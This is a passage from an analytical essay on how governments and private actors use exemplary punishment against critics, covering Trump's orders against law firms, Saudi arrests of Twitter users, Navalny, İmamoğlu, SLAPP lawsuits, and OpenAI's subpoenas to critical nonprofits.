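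Emigration figures show no jump after the crackdown. The consultancy Henley & Partners, which sells advice on foreign residence, estimated that China lost a net 10,800 millionaires in 2022 and 13,800 in 2023. Its data supplier had put the loss at about 16,000 in 2019, before the crackdown. Closed borders held the 2022 figure down, and critics doubt that the supplier can track millionaires accurately. The "errors and omissions" item in China's balance of payments, which tends to include hidden outflows, exceeded $100 billion in both 2019 and 2021. Wealthy Chinese were already moving money and relatives abroad, so any extra exit after 2020 is hard to detect.

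### American law firms and the executive orders

In 2025 Donald Trump's administration issued orders punishing several large American law firms, which could sue to challenge them. The orders suspended security clearances held by the firms' lawyers, restricted their access to federal buildings and officials, and threatened their clients' government contracts. Perkins Coie received the first full order on 6 March.

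The administration accused Perkins Coie of racial discrimination in hiring and of dishonest and dangerous activity, citing its work for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. In other orders, Trump objected to firms' unpaid work for causes he opposed. According to Law360's *BigLaw Shying Away From Some Pro Bono Work 'Out Of Fear'*, he accused Jenner & Block of supporting attacks on women and children by rejecting "the biological reality of sex", and WilmerHale of helping noncitizens vote. WilmerHale had also employed Robert Mueller, who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election.

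| Firm | Government action | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | Order, 6 March | Sued | Judge struck down order, 2 May |
| Paul Weiss | Order, 14 March | Settled for $40 million of free work | Trump withdrew order |
| Jenner & Block | Order, 25 March | Sued | Judge struck down order, 23 May |
| WilmerHale | Order, 27 March | Sued | Judge struck down order, 27 May |
| Susman Godfrey | Order, 9 April | Sued | Judge struck down order, 27 June |
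| Skadden, Willkie Farr, Milbank, Cadwalader | No order | Settled for $100 million each | No order |
| Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher, A&O Shearman | Inquiry into diversity policies, no order | Settled for $125 million each | No order |

The nine settlements totaled $940 million. Eight were with law firms that had not received an order, clear cases of preemptive loyalty. Axios' *As Big Law folds to Trump, some D.C. firms are fighting* (2025) reports that as more firms gave in, Trump obtained bigger concessions with weaker threats.

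The firms that sued had better proof of a political motive than Khodorkovsky did, because Trump's orders put his objections to their clients and lawsuits in writing. JURIST's *US judge rules Trump order against law firm Perkins Coie unconstitutional* (2025) reports that Judge Beryl Howell condemned the order as an attack on the independence of lawyers. In WilmerHale's case, another judge found retaliation that violated the First and Fifth Amendments, which protect free speech and due process.

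The Justice Department appealed. On 2 March 2026 it told the appeals court that it would drop the cases, then changed its mind, and the court let it continue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. Three judges heard the appeals together on 14 May. The department argued that the president had constitutional authority to revoke security clearances, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal*. That argument is stronger for clearances than for the orders' other provisions, because courts have traditionally been reluctant to second-guess decisions about who may see classified information.

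### Why rival firms did not resist together

A firm could prefer to settle even if it were certain to win in court. If nervous clients would take $60 million of business elsewhere before the ruling, settling for $40 million of free work would cost the firm less than fighting the case.

Those clients can leave only because other firms will take them. If every large firm turned them away, the targeted firm would lose little and sue. But each rival gains by accepting the clients, whatever the others do, and a formal agreement to refuse them would probably break antitrust law. Paul Weiss's chairman, Brad Karp, told his colleagues that he had hoped other firms would support Paul Weiss, but that some had instead tried to poach its clients and lawyers.

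Partners in a law firm can also leave quickly and take clients with them. In Hirschman's terms, easy exit weakened voice inside the firm, because a chairman who wanted to fight had to worry about losing the merger partners, who need federal agencies to approve their clients' deals. Susman Godfrey does little except litigation, so it had less of this business to lose and more reputation to gain from a fight. Settling also risked departures, and several leading litigators left Paul Weiss that May to start their own firm.

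In April 2025, 508 law firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie, but most of the major firms did not, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Over 500 Law Firms Challenge Trump's Attack on the Rule of Law* (2025). A small firm risked little by signing, since few of its clients were federal contractors and Trump was unlikely to notice it among hundreds of others.

### What the firms stopped doing

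Large law firms represented the plaintiffs in 15% of challenges to Trump's executive orders between January and mid-September 2025, down from roughly 75% in the same part of his first term, according to The Washington Post's *Nation's biggest law firms back off from challenging Trump policies*. The drop overstates the firms' retreat if the total number of lawsuits grew. For example, if the firms had handled 30 of 40 cases in 2017 and 30 of 200 in 2025, their share would have fallen from 75% to 15% even though they took on as many cases as before. Nonprofit groups and Democratic state governments had also prepared to bring cases.

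Reuters also examined a wider class of lawsuits, those brought under the law that governs how federal agencies make decisions. The 50 highest-grossing firms handled 3% of them, down from almost 9% in the first term, according to Best Law Firms' *DEI and Pro Bono Crumble as Trump Bulldozes Big Law*. Reuters' *How Trump's crackdown on law firms is undermining legal defenses* offers more direct evidence from interviews, in which fourteen civil rights groups said firms they relied on had hesitated, turned them down or kept their help secret. Growth in the number of lawsuits could lower the firms' share, but it can't explain refusals. Because some help is secret, court records miss some of the work firms still do. The secrecy is also an unusual kind of preference falsification, since these firms hide what they are doing as well as what they think.

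Firms also changed what they said in public. Reuters found that 46 of the 50 had removed or altered references to diversity on their websites, and 17 had stopped mentioning immigration or racial justice in descriptions of their unpaid work. Federal inquiries into diversity hiring gave firms a separate legal reason to change the diversity references, but not to stop mentioning immigration or racial justice in their unpaid work.

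Some firms that had settled still opposed the administration in court. By September 2025 Milbank was challenging Trump's tariffs and Latham had sued over a halted wind farm, according to Above the Law's *There's No Absolution for Biglaw Firms Suing the Administration* (2025). The free work has been modest so far. Kirkland told members of Congress in November 2026 that it had given federal agencies and a related investment body 6,491 hours, worth $11.8 million, and had refused two requests, according to The Dispute Index's *Kirkland & Ellis free legal work for the Trump administration* (2026). Elias's *Big Law sold out to save itself* reports another $18.7 million of free work for other clients in causes Trump had listed. Together these amounts are about a quarter of the $125 million Kirkland promised. Kirkland says the agreement has not changed which cases it accepts.

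It is unclear whether the firms that settled or those that sued fared better. Lat's *Trump Deals For Biglaw Are A Data Point* compares 14 targeted firms and finds that the deals might be affecting headcounts without fundamentally changing firms' prospects. Settling has not fully protected firms. *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (Masnick, 2026) reports that the Justice Department subpoenaed all nine settling firms in July 2026 for their communications about the deals, and that some feared a new executive order if they resisted. The four firms that sued also received subpoenas, but they had court rulings in their favour.

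Those rulings did not bring most large firms back. In January 2026, *Nonprofits, Not BigLaw, Lead Legal Challenges To Trump* (Karp, 2026) reviewed more than 400 lawsuits and found that most large firms were still staying out. Independent courts could cancel the punishment, but firms still knew that a president might try again and that their rivals had not helped.

### Advisers who know less

Preference falsification also misleads the ruler, who hears the same praise as everyone else. The more people fear a dictator, the less he can learn about what they really think, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma.

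In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2023) describe how a repressive ruler can also become ignorant by choosing ignorant advisers. In their model of "degenerate autocracy", a dictator is sometimes vulnerable to a challenger. A strong response takes a lot of resources but always saves him, while a weak one takes none but fails if he is vulnerable. He relies on an adviser to tell him which he needs. A competent adviser can recognise real danger, and so also knows when a lie would bring the challenger to power.

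For example, suppose the dictator is vulnerable 20% of the time, pays a loyal adviser 10 and inflicts a loss of 10 for a failed betrayal. A perfectly informed adviser who sees that the dictator is vulnerable knows that betrayal will succeed, so any offer above 10 from the challenger is enough. An adviser who can't tell when the dictator is vulnerable gives betrayal only a 20% chance of success and won't risk it for less than 90. But this second adviser recommends the strong response every time, so the dictator also mounts it needlessly in the 80% of cases when he is safe.

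Past repression makes the problem worse, because a dictator with more to fear from losing power accepts worse advice in return for loyalty. Egorov and Sonin illustrate the theory with disasters such as Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait, but examples chosen because they ended badly can't show how common the pattern is. Egorov and Sonin also acknowledge that Francisco Franco of Spain appointed competent reformers late in his rule.

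Advisers may fail to tell a dictator the truth because they gain from misleading him, because they don't know it, or because they know it but are afraid to speak. In July 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent Mao Zedong a private letter criticising the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to rapidly industrialise the countryside. Mao circulated the letter to the other leaders, accused Peng of heading an anti-party clique and dismissed him, then began a campaign against officials who shared his doubts. Local officials had already been exaggerating their harvests since 1958. But Mao had called a meeting of leaders that summer partly to correct the Great Leap's excesses, and after Peng's dismissal few officials dared to tell him that people were starving. The famine lasted until 1961 and killed tens of millions.

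## When punishment backfires

Mao's dismissal of Peng Dehuai frightened other officials into silence. Some punishments silence only the target, and others backfire by increasing opposition. A failed deterrent is easy to mistake for a backfire because critics carry on after the punishment in both cases. Showing that a punishment backfired requires evidence that people oppose the ruler more than they would have without it.

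### Saudi critics on Twitter

For *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (2020), Pan and Siegel searched news and human rights reports for well-known people whom Saudi Arabia had jailed over their online activity between 2010 and 2017. They found 49, of whom 36 still had active Twitter accounts in January 2017. The group included Sunni clerics, Shia activists and women's rights campaigners such as Loujain al-Hathloul, whom police arrested in 2014 after she live-tweeted her attempt to drive into the country. Pan and Siegel analysed over 300 million tweets by the jailed people, their followers and other prominent Saudis, as well as Google searches for the jailed people's names.

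Prison did deter the people who went there. The government had released 25 of them by the time of the study, and they tweeted less in the year after their release than in the year before their arrest. Arabic speakers rated the tweets' tone towards the regime from -1 (critical) to 1 (supportive). The average rose from about -0.7 in the month before arrest to +0.15 in the month after release. Over the following year it turned negative again, but less so than before their arrest.

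The number of tweets rises and falls for many reasons, so Pan and Siegel used a placebo test to check whether the changes around the arrests could be coincidences. They picked random dates, measured the change in tweeting as if the arrests had happened then, and repeated this 10,000 times. The fall in tweeting around the real arrests was clearly unusual compared with the changes around the random dates. The followers' retweets, replies and mentions of the jailed people showed no such fall, and the change around the real arrests was in the middle of the results for the random dates. The test can show that a change is unusual, but it can't prove that the arrests caused it, because the controversy that led to an arrest could also have affected how much people tweeted.

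Followers' own political tweets became more critical of the regime, though the difference was not consistently statistically significant. They also shared the jailed people's tweets more. The jailed people's average tweet got 13 retweets in the year before arrest and 60 in the year after release. Google searches for their names rose sharply after the arrests and soon fell. Pan and Siegel also studied 14 prominent Saudis who had tweeted about similar things but had not gone to jail, and found no significant change in how much they tweeted or how critical they were.

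This is better evidence that the arrests failed to deter others than that they backfired. To measure followers' tone, the researchers sampled only people who had engaged with a jailed person both before and after the arrest. That excluded bold newcomers, but also anyone who was frightened away altogether. If half of a cleric's followers had fallen silent and the rest had grown angrier, the sample would have contained only the angry half. Mass silence is unlikely, however, because total engagement held up even without counting the newcomers.

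The 14 comparable figures are a weak control group. Pan and Siegel chose them because they seemed likely to feel threatened, and did not intend the matching to support causal inference. They often had to exclude the closest match for a jailed person because that match had also been jailed, so the 14 may have been people the government was more willing to tolerate. At least two of the 14 later lived abroad. The tweet analysis also leaves out the 13 jailed people without active accounts, who may have been the most frightened.

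The data end in January 2017, before the government arrested prominent clerics that September and detained princes and businessmen in the Ritz-Carlton that November. Since then, Saudi courts have also made examples of obscure people. In 2022 a court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student with a small following, to 34 years for her tweets, although later rulings cut the term and she was released in 2025. Pan and Siegel would expect such cases to deter more. Ordinary users learn little about their own risk from a famous cleric's arrest, and other famous clerics already knew they might be arrested at any time.

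### Attention, anger and a date for the protest

The retweets and Google searches suggest that an arrest can help the opposition by bringing a critic to the attention of people who had not been listening. People who would protest only in a large crowd also need to know when and where the others will turn up, and an arrest or a court hearing can give them an obvious time and place. In Kuran's terms, many people then see one another cross their thresholds at once.

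Anger at repression can also lead people to protest. About 70% of more than 1,000 protesters interviewed in Kyiv in December 2013 said the police violence of 30 November was a main reason they joined. In Istanbul's Gezi Park in June 2013, about half of over 4,400 protesters said they had joined after seeing the government's repression. Both surveys questioned only protesters, so they can't show how many people the police scared into staying home.

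In *Why Do People Join Backlash Protests?* (2018), Selim Erdem Aytaç, Luis Schiumerini and Susan Stokes tested the effect of anger with an experiment in Turkey after the Gezi protests. Repression seemed to affect people's willingness to protest more through their emotions than by changing what they believed about the government. Fear, unlike anger, can make people less willing to take part in dissent, as Lauren Young (2019) found when she had some opposition supporters in Zimbabwe think about things that frightened them. Both experiments concern repression in general, and experiments on how people react when a ruler jails a particular opposition leader seem to be rare.

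### Was the arrest justified?

Punishment may also change what people think of the ruler and the activist. In *Institutions, Repression and the Spread of Protest*, Shadmehr and Boleslavsky model a public that does not know which of them to trust. The activist may want reforms that would benefit the public or harmful ones, such as a theocracy. A good ruler wants what the public wants, while a bad one prefers no reform. The ruler knows what the activist wants, but the public sees only the arrest. The public then decides whether to join the activist's protest. In the model, joining always topples the ruler and brings in the activist's reforms.

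In this model, a good ruler never jails a good activist, and a bad ruler always jails a bad one. An arrest therefore lowers the public's opinion of both the ruler and the activist. Suppose, for example, that each is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a bad ruler tries to jail every activist. The public gains 10 from good reforms, loses 10 from bad ones, and loses 4 if a bad ruler stays in power.

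| Assumption | Chance that the ruler is bad | Chance that the activist is bad | Expected value of protesting | Expected value of staying home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any arrest | 50% | 50% | | |
| Good rulers always jail bad activists | 67% | 67% | -3.3 | -2.7 |
| Good rulers jail bad activists half the time | 80% | 60% | -2.0 | -3.2 |
| The same, but foreign pressure stops half of a bad ruler's arrests of good activists | 75% | 75% | -5.0 | -3.0 |

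If good rulers always jail bad activists, people stay at home after an arrest. If good rulers jail them only half the time, the same arrest makes the ruler look worse and the activist look better, so people protest. These expectations can sustain themselves, because when people expect good rulers to jail bad activists, they don't protest an arrest, so good rulers can safely make one.

Shadmehr and Boleslavsky find that weak foreign pressure can increase unjust repression, whereas sufficiently strong pressure reduces it. The increase follows from the last row. Because foreign pressure prevents some unjust arrests, people are readier to believe that anyone still imprisoned deserves it. They stay at home instead of protesting, so a bad ruler can try to jail more good activists.

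The public is often as unsure about activists as the model assumes. In a survey of about 2,600 Turks in July 2013, over 55% agreed that the Gezi protests were a foreign plot and about 27% disagreed. But Aytaç and his colleagues note that few people in a polarised country are undecided about the government, so an arrest is likely to change fewer opinions.

### Keeping outrage down

*Repression, backfire, and the theory of transformative events* (Hess and Martin, 2006) argues that repression backfires only if people think it is unjust and the news reaches enough of them that the authorities have to take notice. Two of its three main cases involve mass violence: police beating salt protesters in India in 1930, and Indonesian troops shooting mourners in Dili, East Timor, in 1991. The third is closer to exemplary punishment. In 1972 the American authorities arrested a doctor, John Richardson,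 for treating cancer patients with laetrile, and the movement for alternative cancer therapies grew enormously. Hess and Martin chose these cases to explore their idea, so the cases do not test it.

They list five ways officials limit outrage: covering up what happened, blackening the victim's name, describing the attack as something else, holding inquiries or trials that give an appearance of justice, and intimidating or bribing witnesses. Martin (2026), in *When repression backfires*, argues that rulers would not need to hide their violence if exemplary violence reliably kept people afraid. A complete cover-up would defeat the purpose of an exemplary punishment, but a criminal charge allows a ruler to publicise the punishment while making it look justified. Charging a critic with fraud damages his reputation, presents his arrest as law enforcement and directs objections to the courts.

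Sparing a critic can be risky too. In 1930 the viceroy of India, Lord Irwin, wrote to his father about whether to arrest Mohandas Gandhi, who was leading a march against the British salt tax. Irwin expected an arrest to offend many Indians who disagreed with Gandhi but revered him as a religious leader. He also worried that leaving Gandhi free might make people think the government was afraid to arrest him. He waited several weeks before having Gandhi arrested.

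### Alexei Navalny

Alexei Navalny was Russia's best-known opposition politician. His Anti-Corruption Foundation published popular videos about officials' hidden wealth, and he had campaign offices across the country. In August 2020 he nearly died of poisoning with the nerve agent Novichok. He recovered in Germany and flew home on 17 January 2021, although he knew he would probably go to prison. The threat of punishment does little to deter someone that willing to suffer. Police arrested him at the airport for breaking the terms of a suspended sentence in an old fraud case, which the European Court of Human Rights had criticised as arbitrary.

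Two days later his team released a film about a Black Sea palace that it said belonged to Putin. The film had over 100 million views within about ten days. The team also called a protest for 23 January, and people came out in more than 100 towns and cities. According to OVD-Info, a Russian group that tracks arrests, police detained about 4,000 people that day and over 5,000 on 31 January. On 2 February a court sent Navalny to prison for more than two and a half years. His team suspended the street protests two days later, saying that carrying on would only lead to thousands more arrests. Another round in April was smaller.

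In June 2021 a Moscow court banned Alexei Navalny's foundation and campaign offices as extremist, which exposed staff and donors to prosecution. Many leading members had fled, and courts later gave several former regional organisers long prison terms. Navalny's arrest had produced a burst of protest, but within five months he had no legal organisation left in Russia.

Polls help to explain why the protests did not grow. The Levada Centre, an independent Russian pollster, found in February 2021 that 48% of Russians thought the prison sentence was fair and 29% thought it unfair. Nearly everyone had heard of the case, but too few thought it unjust. Approval of Navalny's activities fell from 20% in September 2020 to 14% in June 2021 and 9% in early 2023, while Putin's approval barely changed in the weeks after the arrest. Because opinion of Navalny fell more than opinion of Putin, the results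 are also closer to the rows in the table where people stay at home. Some respondents were probably afraid to praise a man whose organisation was illegal, so the fall in Navalny's approval may partly be preference falsification.

Courts lengthened Navalny's sentence twice, eventually to 19 years. Unlike Stalin's defendants, he never confessed, and he used his hearings to mock the judges and condemn the invasion of Ukraine. He died in an Arctic prison on 16 February 2024, aged 47. The Russian authorities said he died of natural causes. In February 2026 five European governments, including Britain and Germany, said tests had found a deadly toxin in samples from his body. Russia rejects this finding.

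After Alexei Navalny died in prison in February 2024, police detained hundreds of people who laid flowers for him, but thousands still queued at his funeral in Moscow. On the last day of the presidential election that March, some Russians gathered at polling stations at noon, a protest he had endorsed. No lasting movement followed inside Russia. His widow, Yulia Navalnaya, leads his supporters from abroad, and in January 2025 a court jailed three of his lawyers for passing on his messages. Wartime laws had also made any public dissent much more dangerous, so his punishment isn't the only reason for the lack of protest.

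### Ekrem İmamoğlu

Turkey still holds competitive elections, so people who are angry about an arrest can vote as well as protest. Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul, was the strongest likely challenger to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. On 18 March 2025 Istanbul University annulled his degree, which he needed to run for president. Police detained him the next day, and a court jailed him on corruption charges on 23 March. His Republican People's Party (CHP) was holding its presidential primary that day and invited everyone to take part. The party counted about 15 million votes, most from non-members.

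The protests were the largest since Gezi, and police detained about 2,000 people in under two weeks. On the day of the arrest, Turkish shares fell almost 9% and the lira briefly lost more than 10% against the dollar. The central bank spent roughly $25 billion of its reserves supporting the currency in the following days and raised its main interest rate from 42.5% to 46% in April. These losses added to the damage the arrest did to Erdoğan, but selling lira out of worry about the economy did not make investors his opponents.

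The government did not retreat, and the corruption trial opened on 9 March 2026 with 414 defendants, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Istanbul court resumes İmamoğlu trial after 40-day recess*. By August the judges had released about half of the 107 defendants who were in custody when it began, but not İmamoğlu. Prosecutors are seeking a sentence of 828 to 2,352 years for him, and he says the case is political, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *İmamoğlu begins 4-day defense in corruption trial*. In November the court had not yet ruled and was due to hear 60 witnesses, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Court to hear witnesses as 3rd hearing opens in Istanbul Municipality case*.

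Smaller cases may remove him from politics sooner. In September 2026 a court gave him two years and one month in prison and a political ban for insulting another mayor. Two earlier trials had ended in acquittal, but an appeals court overturned both rulings on procedural grounds, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *İmamoğlu handed jail term, political ban in insult case*. On 18 November another court imposed the same term and a further ban over alleged vote-buying at the CHP's 2023 congress. He can appeal that ban, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Ekrem Imamoglu?* (2026). If Erdoğan mainly wants to keep İmamoğlu off the ballot, the prosecutions can do that even if they make him more popular.

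The courts also acted against İmamoğlu's party, the CHP. In May 2026 an appeals court annulled its 2023 congress, removing Özgür Özel as leader and reinstating his predecessor, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu. In July Özel founded the New Party with about 90 members of parliament. İmamoğlu has joined it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Court hands prison term, political ban on İmamoğlu over CHP 2023 congress*.

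Most opposition voters followed Özel. In Gündemar's October 2026 survey, the New Party had 30.3%, Erdoğan's AK Party 28.2% and the CHP 1.9%, according to The Levant Files' *Is This Turkey's New Political Map?* (2026). Most other firms put the AK Party first, and one average of recent polls has it ahead by 29.8% to 26.6%. In an earlier MetroPOLL survey, 46.1% of respondents said they could vote for a new party that included both Özel and İmamoğlu, according to Samanyolu Haber's *MetroPOLL anketi* (2026). That figure measures potential support, and far more people say they could vote for a party than choose it from a full list.

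It is harder to say whether the arrest itself won the opposition votes. Gündemar's polls put the CHP between 33% and 37% from June 2025 to April 2026, usually ahead of the AK Party. But the CHP had already won almost 38% in the local elections of March 2024, a year before the arrest. The polls show that the prosecutions failed to break up the opposition's support, but they are weaker evidence that the prosecutions increased it.

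Some elites responded differently from the voters. In August 2025 Özlem Çerçioğlu, the CHP mayor of Aydın, joined the AK Party. Özel claimed that she had to choose between changing parties and going to jail, which she denied. If he was right, the prosecutions that brought crowds onto the streets also frightened at least one politician into changing sides.

### When a martyr outlasts the repression

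The Philippine opposition leader Benigno Aquino also flew home from exile knowing the danger. A gunman shot him dead at Manila airport in August 1983 as soldiers led him off the plane. His widow, Corazon, ran against President Ferdinand Marcos in an early election in February 1986. When Marcos claimed victory, part of the army rebelled, huge crowds protected the rebels, and she became president.

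Yulia Navalnaya has had no such opportunity. Aquino's supporters still had parties and a powerful Catholic Church inside the country, and Marcos, who was ill and short of money, called an election that they had some chance of winning. Campaigners abroad kept publicising the Dili massacre in East Timor, but the referendum on independence came only after the Indonesian ruler Suharto fell in 1998. A martyr's influence seems to last when an organisation that the ruler can't destroy continues the campaign until the ruler is weak for other reasons. By that standard, İmamoğlu's supporters are better placed than Navalny's, as long as they still have a party and an election to prepare for.

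The Aquino and Dili killings are famous because they backfired. Indonesian troops had carried out other massacres in East Timor, but Martin points out that these caused no comparable outrage, partly because no Western journalists saw them. Successes are even harder to find for exemplary punishment, since nobody writes about protests that people were too scared to hold. If 10 of 100 punishments backfire, and historians write about all 10 but only 10 of the 90 that worked, half of the recorded cases will be backfires, although the true rate is 10%. Pan and Siegel reduced this problem by looking for every well-known Saudi arrest, whatever its outcome.

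There is also a bias in the other direction, because rulers who expect a punishment to backfire may decide against it, as Irwin did for a while with Gandhi. The people they do punish will therefore tend to have fewer or more easily frightened supporters, so even a complete list of punishments would make jailing a popular critic look safer than it is.

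## Private actors who use courts and regulators against critics

A company can sue a critic, though it can't jail one or bar a law firm from federal buildings the way Donald Trump did in 2025. A court will make the critic respond even if the claim is weak. A strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP, is meant to silence a critic through legal costs and fear more than to win.

Suppose a company with revenue of $1 billion a year sues a blogger for $1 million over an accurate article. She has a 95% chance of winning, so her expected damages are only $50,000. But a full defence costs $300,000, and under the usual American rule she can't recover that even if she wins. The company takes in that much in less than three hours, while the blogger, who has $200,000 in savings, will run out of money before the verdict. If the company offers to drop the suit in return for a retraction,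 she should probably accept.

Other bloggers learn from the suit that the company will spend heavily to ruin a critic, though they may never find out whether the article was accurate. The suit works like the chain store's price war, which loses money in one town but keeps competitors out of the others.

American courts also let each side demand the other's documents before trial, a process called discovery. The blogger may have to hand over private emails, including messages from people who spoke to her in confidence. Courts can order people outside the case to produce documents too.

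A complaint to a regulator or prosecutor costs even less than a lawsuit, because officials investigate at public expense. They may sometimes investigate without a complaint. In November 2023 Elon Musk's social network X sued Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had reported advertisements appearing beside neo-Nazi posts. X accused Media Matters of manipulating the feed to produce those pairings. The same day, the attorney general of Texas announced his own investigation of Media Matters. He had political reasons to investigate without any request from Musk, but Media Matters had to pay lawyers to deal with both the lawsuit and the investigation. A federal appeals court later upheld an order blocking the attorney general's demand for documents because it was probably retaliatory.

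### Counting SLAPPs in Europe

The Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe (CASE), an alliance of campaign groups, has recorded 1,303 SLAPPs since 2010, according to SafeJournalists' *2025 Report*. The coalition's researchers gather cases from member groups, journalists and lawyers, and check them for signs of abuse, such as exaggerated claims for damages.

| CASE report | Total since 2010 | Filed in the latest year covered | Older cases newly found |
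|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 820 | 161 | 39 |
| 2024 | 1,049 | 166 | 63 |
| 2025 | 1,303 | 167 | 87 |

The number of SLAPPs filed each year has barely changed in CASE's reports, although CASE describes them as rising. The cumulative total can only grow, and part of its growth comes from older cases that researchers had missed. Businesses brought 42.5% of the first 1,049 suits and politicians 35.5%, according to Roberts Lyer and Maassen.

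The true number of SLAPPs could be far higher. Croatian courts issued over 1,300 rulings between 2016 and 2023 in cases with at least one sign of a SLAPP, according to SafeJournalists' *Lawsuits increasingly used to silence journalists and activists across Europe*. One sign is a loose standard, though, and a single case can produce several rulings. A few targets can also distort national figures. Malta, with about half a million people, had 91 of the first 1,049 cases, many of them against the journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia, who was facing 48 lawsuits when a car bomb killed her in 2017.

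These figures exclude critics who gave in after a threatening letter. CASE also counts only lawsuits, so its figures don't measure how many journalists avoided a subject because someone had sued a colleague.

### Energy Transfer and Greenpeace

Energy Transfer, a Texas company, built the Dakota Access oil pipeline, which passes near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation in North Dakota. Thousands of people protested there in 2016 and 2017. The company sued Greenpeace in federal court in 2017, and its chief executive, Kelcy Warren, said in a television interview that his main aim was to send a message rather than win damages. A judge dismissed the case in 2019, and Energy Transfer sued again in state court a week later.

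In March 2025 a jury in Morton County, where the protests had taken place, ordered three Greenpeace organisations to pay about $667 million. It found that Greenpeace had incited illegal acts against the company and published false statements that harmed its reputation. Judge James Gion later cut the award to $345 million. On 2 November 2026 he denied a new trial, according to KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026), and Greenpeace is appealing to the state's supreme court.

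Greenpeace argues that the jury pool was biased, because many residents have bad memories of the protests and the local economy depends on energy. Residents had also received mailers criticising the protests before the trial. Gion replied that every juror had promised under oath to be impartial. Greenpeace (2026) also accuses Energy Transfer of rewriting history by erasing the Indigenous leaders of the protests. The company says a unanimous jury held Greenpeace responsible for harm it had caused.

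Warren's remark makes the lawsuit look like an attempt at exemplary punishment, whatever the merits of the claim. If the jury was right, other groups can stay safe by not inciting crimes or publishing falsehoods. But if Greenpeace is right that it played a minor part in a protest led by others, other groups would have to avoid any protest where a stranger might break the law. Until the appeal is over, a cautious group's lawyers may well advise it to avoid such protests.

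### Peter Thiel and Gawker

Gawker Media ran blogs that published gossip other outlets would not publish. In 2007 a post on one of them said that the investor Peter Thiel was gay, which he had not said publicly. In 2012 Gawker posted part of a video of the wrestler Hulk Hogan having sex. Hogan said someone had filmed him without his knowledge, and he sued for invasion of privacy. Gawker argued that the video was newsworthy because he had often talked about his sex life in public.

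In March 2016 a Florida jury awarded Hogan $140 million. Two months later, Forbes revealed that Thiel had been secretly paying for the lawsuit. Thiel told the *New York Times* that he had spent about $10 million on Hogan's case and others against Gawker, and described his motive as "specific deterrence" rather than revenge. Gawker filed for bankruptcy that June, closed its main site in August and later settled with Hogan for $31 million.

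Bankruptcy kept Gawker from repeating the offence, so Thiel achieved incapacitation as well as deterrence. Hogan's lawyers had dropped a claim that Gawker's insurance might have covered, which suggests that someone on his side cared more about hurting Gawker than collecting the money. But Hogan's grievance was real, and without Thiel's help he might have had to settle for little. Other editors could take the case as a warning against publishing sex tapes, which most of them didn't do anyway, or against offending billionaires, though they had no reason to draw the second lesson until Thiel's role became public.

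### OpenAI's subpoenas

A company can also obtain a critic's documents without suing the critic. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued to stop it from becoming a conventional for-profit company, and OpenAI countersued in April 2025. OpenAI then sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticised it.

A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, at his home during dinner. Calvin said it demanded his private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode was supporting. The Midas Project, a small watchdog, said OpenAI had asked for its communications with journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees about the company's restructuring.

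OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics. He noted that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and described subpoenas as a normal part of litigation. That is a reasonable explanation for asking Encode about Musk's money, but a weaker one for asking about a state bill or for questioning the Midas Project, which had not joined the lawsuit.

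Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, denied receiving money from Musk. Calvin said he had handed over no documents. They published their accounts that October, and Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI executive, publicly criticised the company's conduct. By then California had passed SB 53, and Calvin has remained a prominent critic of the industry. But Johnston said insurers had refused to cover his organisation because of the dispute. That would worry other small groups even if they had nothing to hide.

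### The campaign against Alex Bores

Campaign money can also be used to punish. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In November 2025 it promised to keep Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, out of Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards.

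The committee spent about $8 million against Bores, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Groups that favour stricter rules spent more than $18 million supporting him, including about $12 million from Public First Action, which has ties to the AI company Anthropic. Micah Lasher beat Bores 39% to 35% in the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026, with 85% of the votes counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). In his concession speech, Bores said powerful people had "decided they wanted to make me an example", according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

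The attack probably did not cause Bores's defeat. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that observers expected Lasher to win and that he had $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Calvin told Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future made him famous, though Calvin campaigns for AI regulation and so has reason to play down the committee's power. The result was a poor warning in any case, because Lasher had himself co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wants to halt data centre construction.

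Some legislators did hesitate before the primary. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican, dropped a broad AI safety bill under pressure from the industry and the White House. In late 2025 the threat of expensive campaigns and federal action seemed able to freeze state legislation, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*. But the super PAC may have had little to do with the hesitation, because Trump had just threatened lawsuits and funding cuts against states that regulated AI. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) attributes Republican legislators' caution to fear of angering the White House.

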